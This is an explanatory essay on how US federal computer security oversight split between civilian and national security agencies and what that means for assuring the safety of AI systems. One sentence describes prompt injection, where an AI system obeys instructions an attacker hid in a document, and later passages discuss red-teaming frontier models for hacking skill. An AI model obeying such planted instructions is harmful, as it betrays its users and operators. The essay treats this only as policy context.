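# Civilian and national security oversight of AI in the United States: how the division affects safety assurance

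## How the United States came to have two systems of computer security oversight

Two sets of institutions oversee the security of US federal government computers. Civilian bodies write and enforce the rules for ordinary systems, such as the ones that pay pensions or process tax returns. Defence and intelligence bodies do the same for "national security systems", which federal law sets apart because they serve intelligence, military, weapons or cryptologic purposes or handle classified information. Every other federal system counts as civilian, even an unclassified payroll database at the Department of Defense.

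Congress divided oversight of federal computer security between civilian and national security agencies in the Computer Security Act of 1987, which President Ronald Reagan signed in January 1988. Federal agencies that buy or build AI today work within the structure that grew from the Act. President Donald Trump revised that structure in June 2026 through three documents. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) covers AI in the national security agencies, and NSPM-12 covers the cybersecurity of national security systems. The NSA is a Defense Department intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect the government's own. The 1987 Act grew out of a dispute over how far that protective work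 should extend.

### Models, systems and uses

An AI model is a large file of numbers learned in training, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. An AI system is a model plus what is built around it so that people can work with it, including the data it can reach, the other software it can operate, the access controls and the user interface. A use is the job that an organisation gives the system. Suppose a company licenses the same language model to a benefits office, which drafts letters with it, and to an intelligence agency, which sorts intercepted messages with it. The two systems share a model but have different data and connections. A mistake in the benefits office's system could confuse a pensioner, while a mistake in the intelligence agency's might do much more harm.

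Different federal offices oversee AI models, the systems built around them, and the uses of those systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes security standards for civilian systems. Computer security law applies to systems, and only a system, not a model, can qualify as a national security system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding rules on how agencies use AI, sets extra requirements for uses it classifies as "high-impact AI", which include those with significant effects on rights or safety. An agency can therefore have a good test result for a model and a valid security approval for the system around it, but no evidence that the combination works for its intended use.

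Safety assurance is evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably in its intended use, checked by someone with the power to reject that evidence. A developer's own test report does not meet this definition if nobody with that power has examined it. An outside laboratory's test of the model alone does not meet it either if an agency then connects the model to data and tools that were not part of the test.

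Computer security is a different property from safety, and the older documents define it narrowly. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) defines systems security as protection against exploitation through interception, unauthorised access and similar intelligence threats, along with measures to ensure authenticity. The U.S. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) gave civilian standards the purpose of controlling loss and unauthorised modification or disclosure of information, and of preventing computer fraud and misuse. Both definitions assume that someone does something they should not, so neither covers a system that gives a confident wrong answer when no one has attacked it. The two properties overlap when an attacker hides instructions in a document and an AI system reads and obeys them, which is a failure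 of both security and safety. But the people who divided federal oversight in the 1980s were arguing about spies, hackers and access to information, and the institutions they designed for those concerns now have the job of checking how AI behaves.

### Reagan's directive and the 1986 policy

In the early 1980s several civilian bodies shared responsibility for the security of ordinary government computers. OMB set policy, the General Services Administration regulated the physical security of computer facilities, and the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), renamed NIST in 1988, wrote technical standards. The NSA protected classified information. The civilian arrangement was not working well. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every one vulnerable to abuse, error or fraud. The House Committee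 on Science, Space, and Technology reported in *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that only five of the 25 had minimum safeguards and only two had adequate training.

Reagan had by then put the Defense Department in charge by signing National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose account appears in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016), says the directive came about because Reagan watched the 1983 film *WarGames* and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether a hacker could really do what the film showed. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, quotes an internal memorandum by Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA's director. Brooks wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive, and that the directive took responsibility away from NBS.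 Both accounts may be true.

The directive was based on a concern that foreign adversaries could learn secrets by gathering enough scraps of unclassified information. Milton Socolar, a senior GAO official, explained this concern more fully in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (Socolar, 1987). He said officials believed that foreign intelligence services, including allied ones, could get into American databases and telephone traffic. Officials feared that these services could combine harmless pieces of information into something harmful, take commercial technology, and learn what the government and individual companies were planning.

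To meet that threat Reagan extended protection beyond classified material to "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm the national security interest. He set up four layers of authority:

- a steering group, mostly of cabinet officers, under the president's national security adviser;
- an interagency committee, under an assistant secretary of defense, to write operating policies;
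- the secretary of defense as "executive agent", responsible for carrying the policies out;
- the director of the NSA as "National Manager", who could vet any standard, method or product for securing government computers and telecommunications, and approve or refuse it.

NBS kept its standards programme, but the Commerce Department could issue only those computer security standards that the steering group approved. The directive also limited the National Manager's powers, which its critics tended to overlook. The National Manager could not examine another department's facilities without the consent of that department's head, or monitor communications without telling the agency concerned.

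GAO's first assessment of the directive was mixed. Reed (1985), in *Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies*, called it a positive step because it finally put someone in charge. But Warren Reed, who directed GAO's information technology work, worried that nobody had defined the new category of sensitive information. Depending on how the steering group interpreted it, the category might include hazardous materials data at the Department of Transportation, flight safety data at the Federal Aviation Administration or monetary policy information at the Federal Reserve. He also worried about confusion over who was responsible, since the directive seemed to give someone else duties that statutes had already assigned to OMB and the Commerce Department. Reed noted that ten of the interagency committee's 22 members came from Defense Department agencies,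 and he cited a tradition that the military should not interfere unnecessarily in civilian agencies' work.

In September 1985 an assistant secretary of defense assured a House committee that the directive dealt solely with information affecting national security. On 29 October 1986, however, John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that went beyond national security. *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (Poindexter, 1986) finally defined the category, calling information sensitive if its loss or misuse could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those other interests included but were not limited to economic, human, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law enforcement information, as well as personal and commercial information that citizens had given to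 the government.

Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, told Congress that he could think of no data worth paying for that fell outside this definition. Poindexter did let each agency head decide which of the agency's information was sensitive, and the National Manager was to help assess systems only on request. EPIC's summary therefore goes further than the texts when it describes the NSA as gaining control over every government system with sensitive information, and then over private systems as well. But the definition covered nearly everything and the Defense Department ran the structure, so an agency head who wanted to refuse had little support for doing so.

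### The argument in Congress

Representative Dan Glickman, a Democrat from Kansas, introduced a computer security bill in June 1985. It began as a training measure centred on NBS and failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed under House procedure at the end of that Congress. In January 1987 Glickman introduced a stronger bill, H.R. 145, which had the same number as the directive it was meant to limit. The hearings produced a fuller debate about civilian and military control of government computing than any of the later changes did.

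Donald Latham, the Defense Department official who chaired the interagency committee, and Lieutenant General William Odom, the NSA's director, led the defence of the directive. They had the stronger case on expertise, since the NSA had been building cryptographic equipment and protecting classified systems for decades and ran a national computer security centre with a training programme. Odom objected that H.R. 145 would have NBS duplicate this work, and that the government would pay for two programmes to secure much the same machines. Latham answered the charge of military control by pointing to the steering group, where civilian cabinet officers outranked the other members. Odom had already written to another House chairman that each agency would decide for itself what was sensitive. David Pronko, a supplier of encryption equipment, told the subcommittees that the NSA was more pragmatic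 and methodical on communications security, while NBS was rather laissez-faire.

Opponents objected to what an intelligence agency would do with the authority, and hardly any of them disputed the NSA's competence. Kammer, speaking for NBS, which stood to gain, said the NSA had technical skills that NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire. Socolar agreed that NBS would need a good deal of strengthening.

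Representative Jack Brooks, whose 1965 act set up the civilian system of computer management, complained that "NSA has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the NSA had no public charter, so citizens would have no redress if it denied them information. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers feared for the exchange of unclassified research. Jack Simpson, whose company ran the Nexis news database, feared restrictions on commercial data services and pointed out that public information undergoes no "magical transformation" when somebody types it into a computer. Bankers objected to the NSA's announcement that it would stop certifying the Data Encryption Standard, an NBS method they relied on for electronic transfers. A BankAmerica manager blamed the decision for a slowdown in the field.

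Glickman also made the constitutional point that an ordinary regulation has to go through public notice and is open to congressional oversight, but the same document may escape both if it is called a national security directive. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, then the largest civilian agency, testified to having neither seen NSDD-145 nor contributed to it. A former Treasury official who had worked under the directive replied that every agency had been invited to the meetings.

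Socolar put the central objection most carefully, arguing that deciding information is sensitive means weighing its protection against open government, commerce and technological progress. Socolar doubted that anyone would give those other interests enough weight with the Defense Department as the guiding force, and called the resulting military control over civilian information "worrisome". The objection survives the best replies from Latham and Odom, because Cabinet officers at the top of a structure do not do its daily work, and an agency that is excellent at keeping secrets can for that reason be a poor judge of what should be secret. The worry about duplication had substance, but the sums were small. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost to NBS at $4 million to $5 million a year, with some $20 million to $25 million across the government for planning and training in the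 first year.

The administration gave way before the vote. On 16 March 1987 Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Poindexter, withdrew the 1986 policy after negotiations with the committees. In May James Miller, the director of OMB, wrote that the administration would support a bill under which NBS would treat the NSA's technical guidelines as advisory.

### What Congress enacted

The House passed the bill in June 1987 and the Senate in December. Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988. Reagan (1988) welcomed the Act as the basis for a "comprehensive and consistent approach" across the government, but it divided computer security oversight into two systems.

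The Act directed NBS to develop standards for protecting sensitive unclassified information in federal computer systems, using the NSA's guidelines only where NBS found them suitable. The secretary of commerce could make the standards compulsory and could waive one for an operator if complying would harm the operator's mission. The president could overrule the secretary but could not delegate that power. Waivers and presidential overrulings both required notice to Congress and publication. Every agency had six months to identify its systems with sensitive information and a year to write a security plan for each, with copies to NBS and the NSA for comment. The Act also created an advisory board to monitor security and privacy, with at least one member from the NSA. The Act defined "computer system" to include software as well as machines, which is broad enough to cover an AI model running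 on an agency's computers.

Socolar had warned that labelling information as sensitive would tend to restrict access to it, whoever applied the label. Congress accepted this concern, and nothing in the Act authorises an agency to withhold information that a citizen requests under the Freedom of Information Act, or to restrict information that is public or privately owned.

The Act exempts two groups of systems, for different reasons. The first group handles classified information or always operates under the rules for it. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology explained that extensive authority over classified information already existed. Some of these systems held classified information on some days and unclassified information on others. The committee exempted them as well so that they would not have to meet NBS's civilian standards, which it called a "second, less stringent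 set of security standards." The second group consists of intelligence, cryptologic, command, weapons and similar mission systems, which an earlier law, the Warner Amendment, had exempted from the government's general rules for computers. The committee wrote that these systems were highly specialised and had traditionally stood outside rules for general-purpose machines.

Neither reason implies that national security systems should have lighter rules. The committee wanted a civilian authority because NSDD-145 could give the national security community "too great a role" in setting standards for civilian agencies. *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar, 1989) describes civilian responsibility for unclassified information as a fundamental purpose of the Act. Congress wanted to keep a military intelligence agency away from civilian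 information. The exemption for mission systems has a weaker basis in tradition than the one for classified systems. The committee pointed to strict existing rules for classified information, but for mission systems it cited only their unusual nature and past practice. The Act sets no standard for either group. Congress left those rules to the executive branch, and presidents have since rewritten them in 1990, 2022 and 2026.

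### The 1989 memorandum

Congress had told NIST and the NSA to cooperate, and in March 1989 they signed an agreement on how to do so. Kammer, by then acting director of NIST, signed for the civilian side, and Vice Admiral William Studeman signed for the NSA. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* (1989) described the agreement as an effort to strengthen protection for thousands of government computers, but GAO viewed it differently.

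The memorandum set up a technical working group of six, three from each agency. Before NIST disclosed any security technique it was to develop for sensitive information, the group would review the matter for consistency with national security. If the two agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and from there it could go to the president through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved. NIST also promised to accept the NSA's security ratings of computer products without evaluating the products again, and to ask for the NSA's help on all cryptographic matters.

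Socolar told a House subcommittee in May 1989 that this appeared to give the NSA more than the consultative role Congress had intended. Under the Act, only the president can overrule a civilian standard, and must do so publicly. The memorandum seemed to allow a standard to be blocked privately before it was issued. NIST replied that the review covered only proposed research in new areas, and that the NSA had given compelling reasons for seeing such projects early. Socolar was not much reassured, because even on that reading the NSA could hold up a project that NIST thought worthwhile, and the Commerce Department would have to appeal to the president to go ahead.

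EPIC goes further, complaining that the memorandum "purported to transfer back" to the NSA what Congress had given to NIST. The text, which Schneier (1996) reprinted in full in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, does not fully support this. It repeats the Act's rule that NIST decides which NSA guidelines are suitable, and it allowed either side to end the agreement on six months' notice. Socolar himself noted that it did not legally bind the secretary of commerce, and he acknowledged that NIST might keep firm control in practice. Later events give EPIC's complaint some support, since by its account the working group went on to develop the Digital Signature Standard and the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that became notorious because the government would have held keys to it. A civilian body with the legal power to decide can still depend on the intelligence agency for all the work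 leading up to its decisions. CAISI, a small office within NIST, could be in a similar position when it tests models for dangers that only classified information fully describes.

### NSD-42 and a settled division

President George H. W. Bush brought the executive branch's own rules into line on 5 July 1990 by issuing National Security Directive 42 (NSD-42). The directive, titled *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (White House, 1990), rescinded NSDD-145, except for some continuing work on telecommunications, but kept most of its organizational structure. The secretary of defense remained executive agent and the director of the NSA remained National Manager. An interagency committee of 21 voting members, chaired by an assistant secretary of defense, wrote the policies. It was later renamed the Committee on National Security Systems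 (CNSS).

Bush made the reach of this oversight much smaller. He gave the committee and the National Manager no authority over systems that were not national security systems, and any policy left over from NSDD-145 ceased to apply to systems under the Computer Security Act. National security systems were still subject to rules. Agencies had to secure them by whatever means were necessary to prevent compromise, denial or exploitation, and had to hold their contractors to the same requirement.

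The directive was also secret. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in September 1990 and received the text, with about two paragraphs missing, in April 1992. So for the directive's first two years, the public could not read the document that governed half of federal computer security, and Glickman's earlier complaint about directives fully applied to it.

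NIST (1991) told agencies to direct questions about unclassified systems to NIST and questions about national security systems to the NSA. The NSA would consider requests to assess other unclassified systems, but agencies were to take those requests to NIST first, and national security systems had priority. There was at least one later attempt to undo this arrangement. President Bill Clinton created a Security Policy Board in 1994, and EPIC reports that the board recommended merging all of the government's computer security functions under the NSA, but the division remained in law.

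### Stronger civilian rules, from 2002 to 2022

The civilian half had its own weakness, because the Act did not require agencies to follow the security plans they wrote. Lynn McNulty, a former associate director for computer security at NIST, called the law a "toothless tiger" for that reason in Nextgov's *Panel plans to beef up Computer Security Act* (1997). In 1987 the House committee had expected OMB to be the watchdog, because it could disapprove an agency's plan.

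Under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, OMB could now require agencies to follow NIST's standards, review their security programmes every year and approve or reject them, and use the budget to enforce its decisions. Agencies had to obtain an independent evaluation of their programmes annually, and OMB had to summarise the results for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Security* explained in 2004 that most of these powers did not extend to national security systems, which the act defined. The exceptions were OMB's budget powers and its reporting to Congress. CNSS set policy for national security systems, as OMB did for civilian ones, and the NSA did the technical work that NIST did on the civilian side. Unlike OMB, CNSS was part of the community it supervised, and the Defense Department chaired it.

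The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 replaced the 2002 law and kept the division between civilian and national security systems. Its main addition was to let the Department of Homeland Security issue binding directives to civilian agencies, for instance to fix a particular flaw by a certain date. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018, now exercises this power. For national security systems, the 2014 law requires the head of each agency to provide protection in proportion to the risk, under standards issued as the president directs. Congress thus made following these standards a legal duty but left their content to the White House.

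By 2022 the older assumption that civilian standards were less strict had begun to look doubtful. In 2021 President Joe Biden had ordered civilian agencies to adopt modern protections such as multi-factor authentication and encryption. On 19 January 2022 he signed National Security Memorandum 8 (NSM-8), which required national security systems to have protections at least equivalent to these. The need for such an order suggests that the exemption of these systems from civilian standards no longer meant stricter treatment in every respect. NSM-8 also authorized the NSA's director, as National Manager, to issue binding operational directives to the owners of national security systems, similar to those already used for civilian agencies.

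### The structure since June 2026

Trump signed NSPM-12, the *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems*, on 12 June 2026. It rescinded NSD-42 and NSM-8 and replaced them with a single framework. The statutes did not change.

| Body | Civilian systems | National security systems |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Sets policy and oversees agencies' compliance | Sits on CNSS and oversees systems that civilian agencies run, except intelligence components |
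| NIST | Writes the security standards; its CAISI evaluates AI models | Supplies standards that apply as a minimum unless CNSS decides otherwise |
| CISA | Directs cyber defence and issues binding directives | Can recommend an adviser to CNSS |
| CNSS | None | Issues binding directives and complementary standards, which adapt NIST's standards |
| NSA | Gives NIST technical advice | Its director, as National Manager, advises CNSS, assesses systems, controls cryptography and issues emergency directives |
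| Department of Defense and Director of National Intelligence | Run civilian systems of their own | Sit on CNSS and hold their own agencies to its rules |

CNSS now has four voting members, down from 21 in 1990: the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence, the director of OMB and the director of the NSA. Each acts through a deputy or a chief information officer, the official who runs an organisation's computing. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, a role the Defense Department had held since 1984. The attorney general, the secretary of commerce, the directors of the CIA and CISA and several others can recommend people to advise the members.

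A committee of four should find it easier to reach decisions, and moving the chair to the White House slightly weakens the Defense Department's control. But the membership now favors defense and intelligence. Two of the four seats belong to the Defense Department, since the NSA is part of it, a third belongs to the intelligence agencies, and OMB holds the last. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, had a vote under NSD-42 and can now only suggest an adviser. Much the same has happened to the Justice Department. The departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Transportation have also lost their seats, although at least State and Energy operate important national security systems. The change reduces the number of people from civilian agencies who help decide the rules for national security systems, but it does not reopen the dispute of 1987, because it gives the NSA no authority over civilian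 systems.

The National Manager, who is the NSA director, has less authority in one respect than under NSM-8. CNSS had 90 days to decide which of the National Manager's binding operational directives to keep and to convert those into its own directives, after which the National Manager was to withdraw the originals. The committee, rather than the National Manager, now issues standing orders. It can require an agency to take any lawful action to protect a national security system from a known or reasonably suspected threat.

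The NSA's director, as National Manager, keeps the power to issue an emergency directive in two situations: when a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk seriously endangers the security of national security systems, or when intelligence shows that an adversary has the ability and intention to target them. The directive goes to the head of the agency through its chief information officer or a similar official. It can require any lawful action in the operation of a system, including a system that a contractor runs for the agency. Under that wording, the National Manager could order an agency to disconnect an AI model that an attacker had found a way to manipulate. The power would not clearly cover a model that kept misidentifying people without having been attacked, because that is a safety problem and the directive requires a threat to information security.

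The National Manager is also the authority on cryptography, proposes the rules on reporting security incidents, and runs a centre that evaluates and certifies the security of national security systems. The manager can examine those systems for weaknesses after telling the agency's chief information officer. The NSA staffs the CNSS secretariat, as it did under the earlier directives, and the Defense Department's chief information officer oversees the staff.

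For decades, national security systems had been largely outside OMB's supervision. OMB has a role because civilian departments also run these systems, for example to handle classified cables or to support a military or intelligence mission. The White House gave two reasons for including it: the systems matter to military and intelligence missions, and the heads of civilian agencies are accountable for the classified material on them. There is also a practical reason, which the memorandum does not spell out. CNSS has no enforcement staff, so its members hold agencies to account through whatever authority each already has. The secretary of defense can give orders within the Defense Department, and the director of national intelligence has authority over the intelligence agencies, but neither has much influence over the Department of Agriculture. OMB does, because it reviews every department's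 budget and already supervises its ordinary computers.

OMB has few people who know classified systems well, so the National Manager is to support it by collecting measurements, assessing systems directly and lending staff to the office of the federal chief information officer, the OMB official who carries out this oversight. The arrangement resembles the one Congress designed for NIST in 1987, with a civilian office in charge and NSA experts supporting it. It also carries the risk that Socolar saw in the 1989 memorandum. If most of the people who can judge a system come from the NSA, OMB may find it hard to disagree with them.

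A clause at the end of NSPM-12 bars any measure implementing the memorandum from impeding the activities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The clause could be read narrowly, to keep a security rule from halting an operation in progress, or broadly, to let an agency resist almost any inconvenient directive by citing its mission. The memorandum does not assign anyone to decide which reading applies.

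## The case for leaving national security AI to national security agencies

People who want separate oversight for national security AI make two claims, often together. The first is that defence and intelligence agencies should set their own rules for the AI they use. The second is that these agencies, above all the NSA, should lead the testing of the most capable commercial models, including models that ordinary businesses and households will use. The second claim needs different reasons because it gives the agencies influence over other people's products as well as their own use of AI.

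Officials have sometimes treated civilian and national security AI together. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (May 2026) reported talks on a framework that would put the Pentagon in charge of safety testing for AI in federal, state and local government. Under that framework, even a county's chatbot for questions about rubbish collection would have depended on a military test. The military's expertise in weapons doesn't justify such a plan. Its supporters would have to show that the Defense Department judges civilian software better than anyone else does.

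### Rules for the agencies' own AI

Trump made the official case for self-regulation in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. He complained that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" and slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors deployed it with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Under the policy's four pillars of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability, agencies are to adopt AI quickly, adapt commercial products where they can, make sure the products work, and hold commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

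Agencies that regulate themselves can still be bound by rules. The assurance pillar requires an agency's AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining that performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllability means being able to monitor and correct the system. These definitions are much closer to safety than the 1980s definitions of computer security were.

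Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, makes this case most persuasively in his essay in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The government depends on AI it did not design and cannot replicate, so he argues that it must build its own means of checking what it buys: independent evaluation, standard tests, a test range and the people to run them. He describes speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off".

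The administration's main argument is that rules for AI in military and intelligence operations should come down the chain of command, along with responsibility for what the AI does. Commanders and agency heads already answer for the weapons and operations under them, and they can change an order or remove a subordinate. By this reasoning, an outside regulator would control part of the outcome without answering for it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* calls accountability a "central pillar" and describes a chain that runs from the American people through their elected president to the warfighter. In his essay in Nguyen and Horowitz, Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, notes that experts from both parties have argued for years that humans must remain responsible for military AI. He sees more continuity with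 Biden's policy than the White House admits.

Horowitz also makes the most damaging objection, that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. He questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) more harshly accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Even under leaders everyone trusted, accountability would mostly operate after something had gone wrong, and the threat of dismissal would not help a commander predict whether a model will misread a radar image.

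A supporter can reply that commanders have always relied on aircraft and missiles they could not inspect themselves, because specialists tested them first, and that NSPM-11 requires testing too. Congress can provide a check from outside the executive branch. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved, and Nguyen thinks the authority to set limits on national security AI belongs with it. This is a good reply, but it implies that responsibility alone does not provide assurance, since commanders also need testers and limits set by Congress. A commander who will be blamed for a failure has good reason to want evidence at least as strong as a civilian official would get.

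Secrecy is a more practical reason for self-regulation. Suppose an agency announces the confidence level below which its image-recognition system refers a case to a human analyst. An adversary can then disguise its vehicles so that thousands of images fall just below that level and overwhelm the analysts. Test results can be just as revealing. An agency would naturally test a system that sorts intercepted messages on real intercepts, and the results would show which languages or sources the agency handles badly. So people with security clearances have to write the rules and run the tests, and some of the details have to stay secret. Parts of NSPM-11 depend on this argument, although Trump did not state it in the memorandum. He ordered a classified annex within 90 days. He also told the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to produce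 standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels".

Secrecy protects bad safeguards as well as good ones. Cryptographers publish their methods and hide only the keys, because a method that many experts have failed to break deserves more trust than one that few have seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that nobody should accept AI outputs purely on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence. But an AI model has nothing quite like a key. An agency can replace a stolen key quickly, whereas a known weakness in a model may last until somebody retrains it. Publishing a list of the situations testers tried would also show attackers which ones they missed.

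The need to protect the details of military missions justifies hiding thresholds, data and detailed results, but not hiding the requirement to test or keeping the results from cleared reviewers outside the agency. The White House seems to accept some of this, since the new test methods must go to the president's science and technology assistant and the national cyber director for review before publication, "where appropriate". The argument for secrecy is also weak for commercial products. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote a letter about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test findings on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day (U.S. Senate, 2026). Protecting the details of military missions would not explain such an order.

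The argument from mission is that rules for one kind of work can be useless for another. A benefits office can tell a claimant that software helped reject a claim and offer an appeal to a human official, but an intelligence agency cannot tell a suspected spy that a model flagged the spy's messages. If a rule required notice and appeal in every case, the agency would have to abandon the system or ignore the rule. On this view, people who understand intelligence work should write the rules for it. NSPM-11 contains a mild version of this idea. In it, Trump ordered CNSS and OMB to write a policy for AI in national security systems that would "maximize consistency" with OMB's civilian rules "to the extent appropriate".

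However, much of these agencies' AI use has nothing to do with spying. In an AI strategy from the Defense Department, also called the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to give three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models through a site called GenAI.mil. Many staff will presumably use these models to draft emails and summarise reports, as civil servants do elsewhere.

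Even in real intelligence work, only some civilian rules fit badly. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that a human will always have to "double-, triple-check" that what the models produce complies with the law, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. A benefits office needs human review too. Supporters of separate oversight could rightly answer that the NSA's reviewer does quite different work, which requires a clearance and knowledge of surveillance law. That difference is a reason to adapt a protection while keeping its substance. Where a benefits claimant could appeal, for example, an intelligence agency could appoint a cleared reviewer from outside the operation with the power to overturn the result.

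### The cost of delay

Responsibility, secrecy and mission are reasons for separate procedures, but not for weaker requirements. Speed is the one argument for accepting weaker requirements. Hegseth wrote in his January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want it to do.

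He reasons that military AI is a race in which rivals will not wait, and that models improve so fast that a long review may end by approving an outdated one. On this view, a delay can do more harm than the flaw a review would have caught. In the strategy that the Department of War issued, he asked for the latest models within 30 days of their public release and set up a monthly board with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. He listed testing and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez) reports that he called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech that month.

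NSA officials have made the same point less forcefully. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". If that lets an analyst find an intruder in a military network a week earlier, an intruder who gets in during a month-long software approval could go undetected for an extra week.

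The argument can be written as an inequality. Let *D* be the harm that comes from waiting for a review, and *H* the harm that a serious flaw would do. Let *p* be the probability that the system has such a flaw and that the review would catch it. Deploying without the review is better when

*D* > *p* × *H*.

The inequality plainly holds for some systems. If hackers are already inside a network, it makes sense to run a half-tested tool that can find them, provided the tool cannot do much damage itself. But the quantities vary enormously between systems. For a system that helps to choose targets, *H* includes the deaths of people nobody meant to attack. Hegseth asserted the inequality for military AI in general without estimating either side of it.

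Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact". But he did not ask for a count of errors or failures, and without one it is hard to see how his department could estimate *p* or *H*. He would probably answer that use is the best test. He wanted small teams to put systems in operators' hands, gather feedback within days and release improvements quickly. That should work for obvious flaws, such as a planning tool sending fuel to the wrong base. It works badly when a system wrongly marks someone as a threat, because the operator may never learn of the mistake.

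The need for speed can justify a lighter check in an emergency, but it does not determine who should write the rules. Delay also harms hospitals and disaster agencies, and a civilian authority can allow emergency waivers. Much of the delay might also be reduced without changing the requirements, for example by hiring more testers or testing models before anyone urgently needs them.

Supporters of self-regulation disagree about whether speed and alignment conflict. Hegseth presents them as a trade-off, but Nguyen says they are not. In his January speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. He did not mention reliability or control, both of which Trump required five months later. Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible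 Innovation, praised NSPM-11 for its attention to testing, technical staff and guidance on autonomous weapons. But Carson's group has also asked Congress to strengthen the AI provisions of the annual defence bill, so its support for the memorandum does not mean it wants to leave everything to the agencies.

### Testing commercial models

The case for having national security agencies lead the testing of commercial models rests mostly on their expertise. In the spring of 2026, officials were preoccupied with hacking, after the AI company Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. To judge such a model, testers have to know what foreign hackers can already do and which networks they are trying to enter. Testers also have to be skilled hackers themselves, and they need clearances because their results could serve as instructions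 for an attack. The NSA has people with this knowledge, skill and clearance, so under this argument it should lead.

Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, and described the agency as the home of "our real computational brains" (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models, or attack them to find their weaknesses.

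The events VandeHei describes are good evidence for part of this case. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the NSA then issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected. The NSA specializes in codebreaking, so it would be odd to handle such a discovery without the agency.

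In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Tom Uren (2026) accepts that intelligence agencies know a great deal about AI and cybersecurity, but points out that developers also worry about models helping people make biological and chemical weapons, which is not really the NSA's field. He concludes that the intelligence agencies should take part in assessing models but should not be solely responsible for it. He also credits CAISI with a head start in building the expertise and infrastructure for testing models, so VandeHei's "only" looks too strong.

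The NSA could borrow biologists from other agencies, but CAISI could equally borrow codebreakers from the NSA. Congress chose a similar arrangement in 1987, when it let NIST's predecessor draw on the NSA's advice and make its own decisions. The NSA's expertise is a reason to include it, but putting it in charge requires a further argument. Himes himself wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that the White House appeared to lean against this while drafting Executive Order 14409, and cites a dispute between the Commerce Department and the spy agencies over the work.

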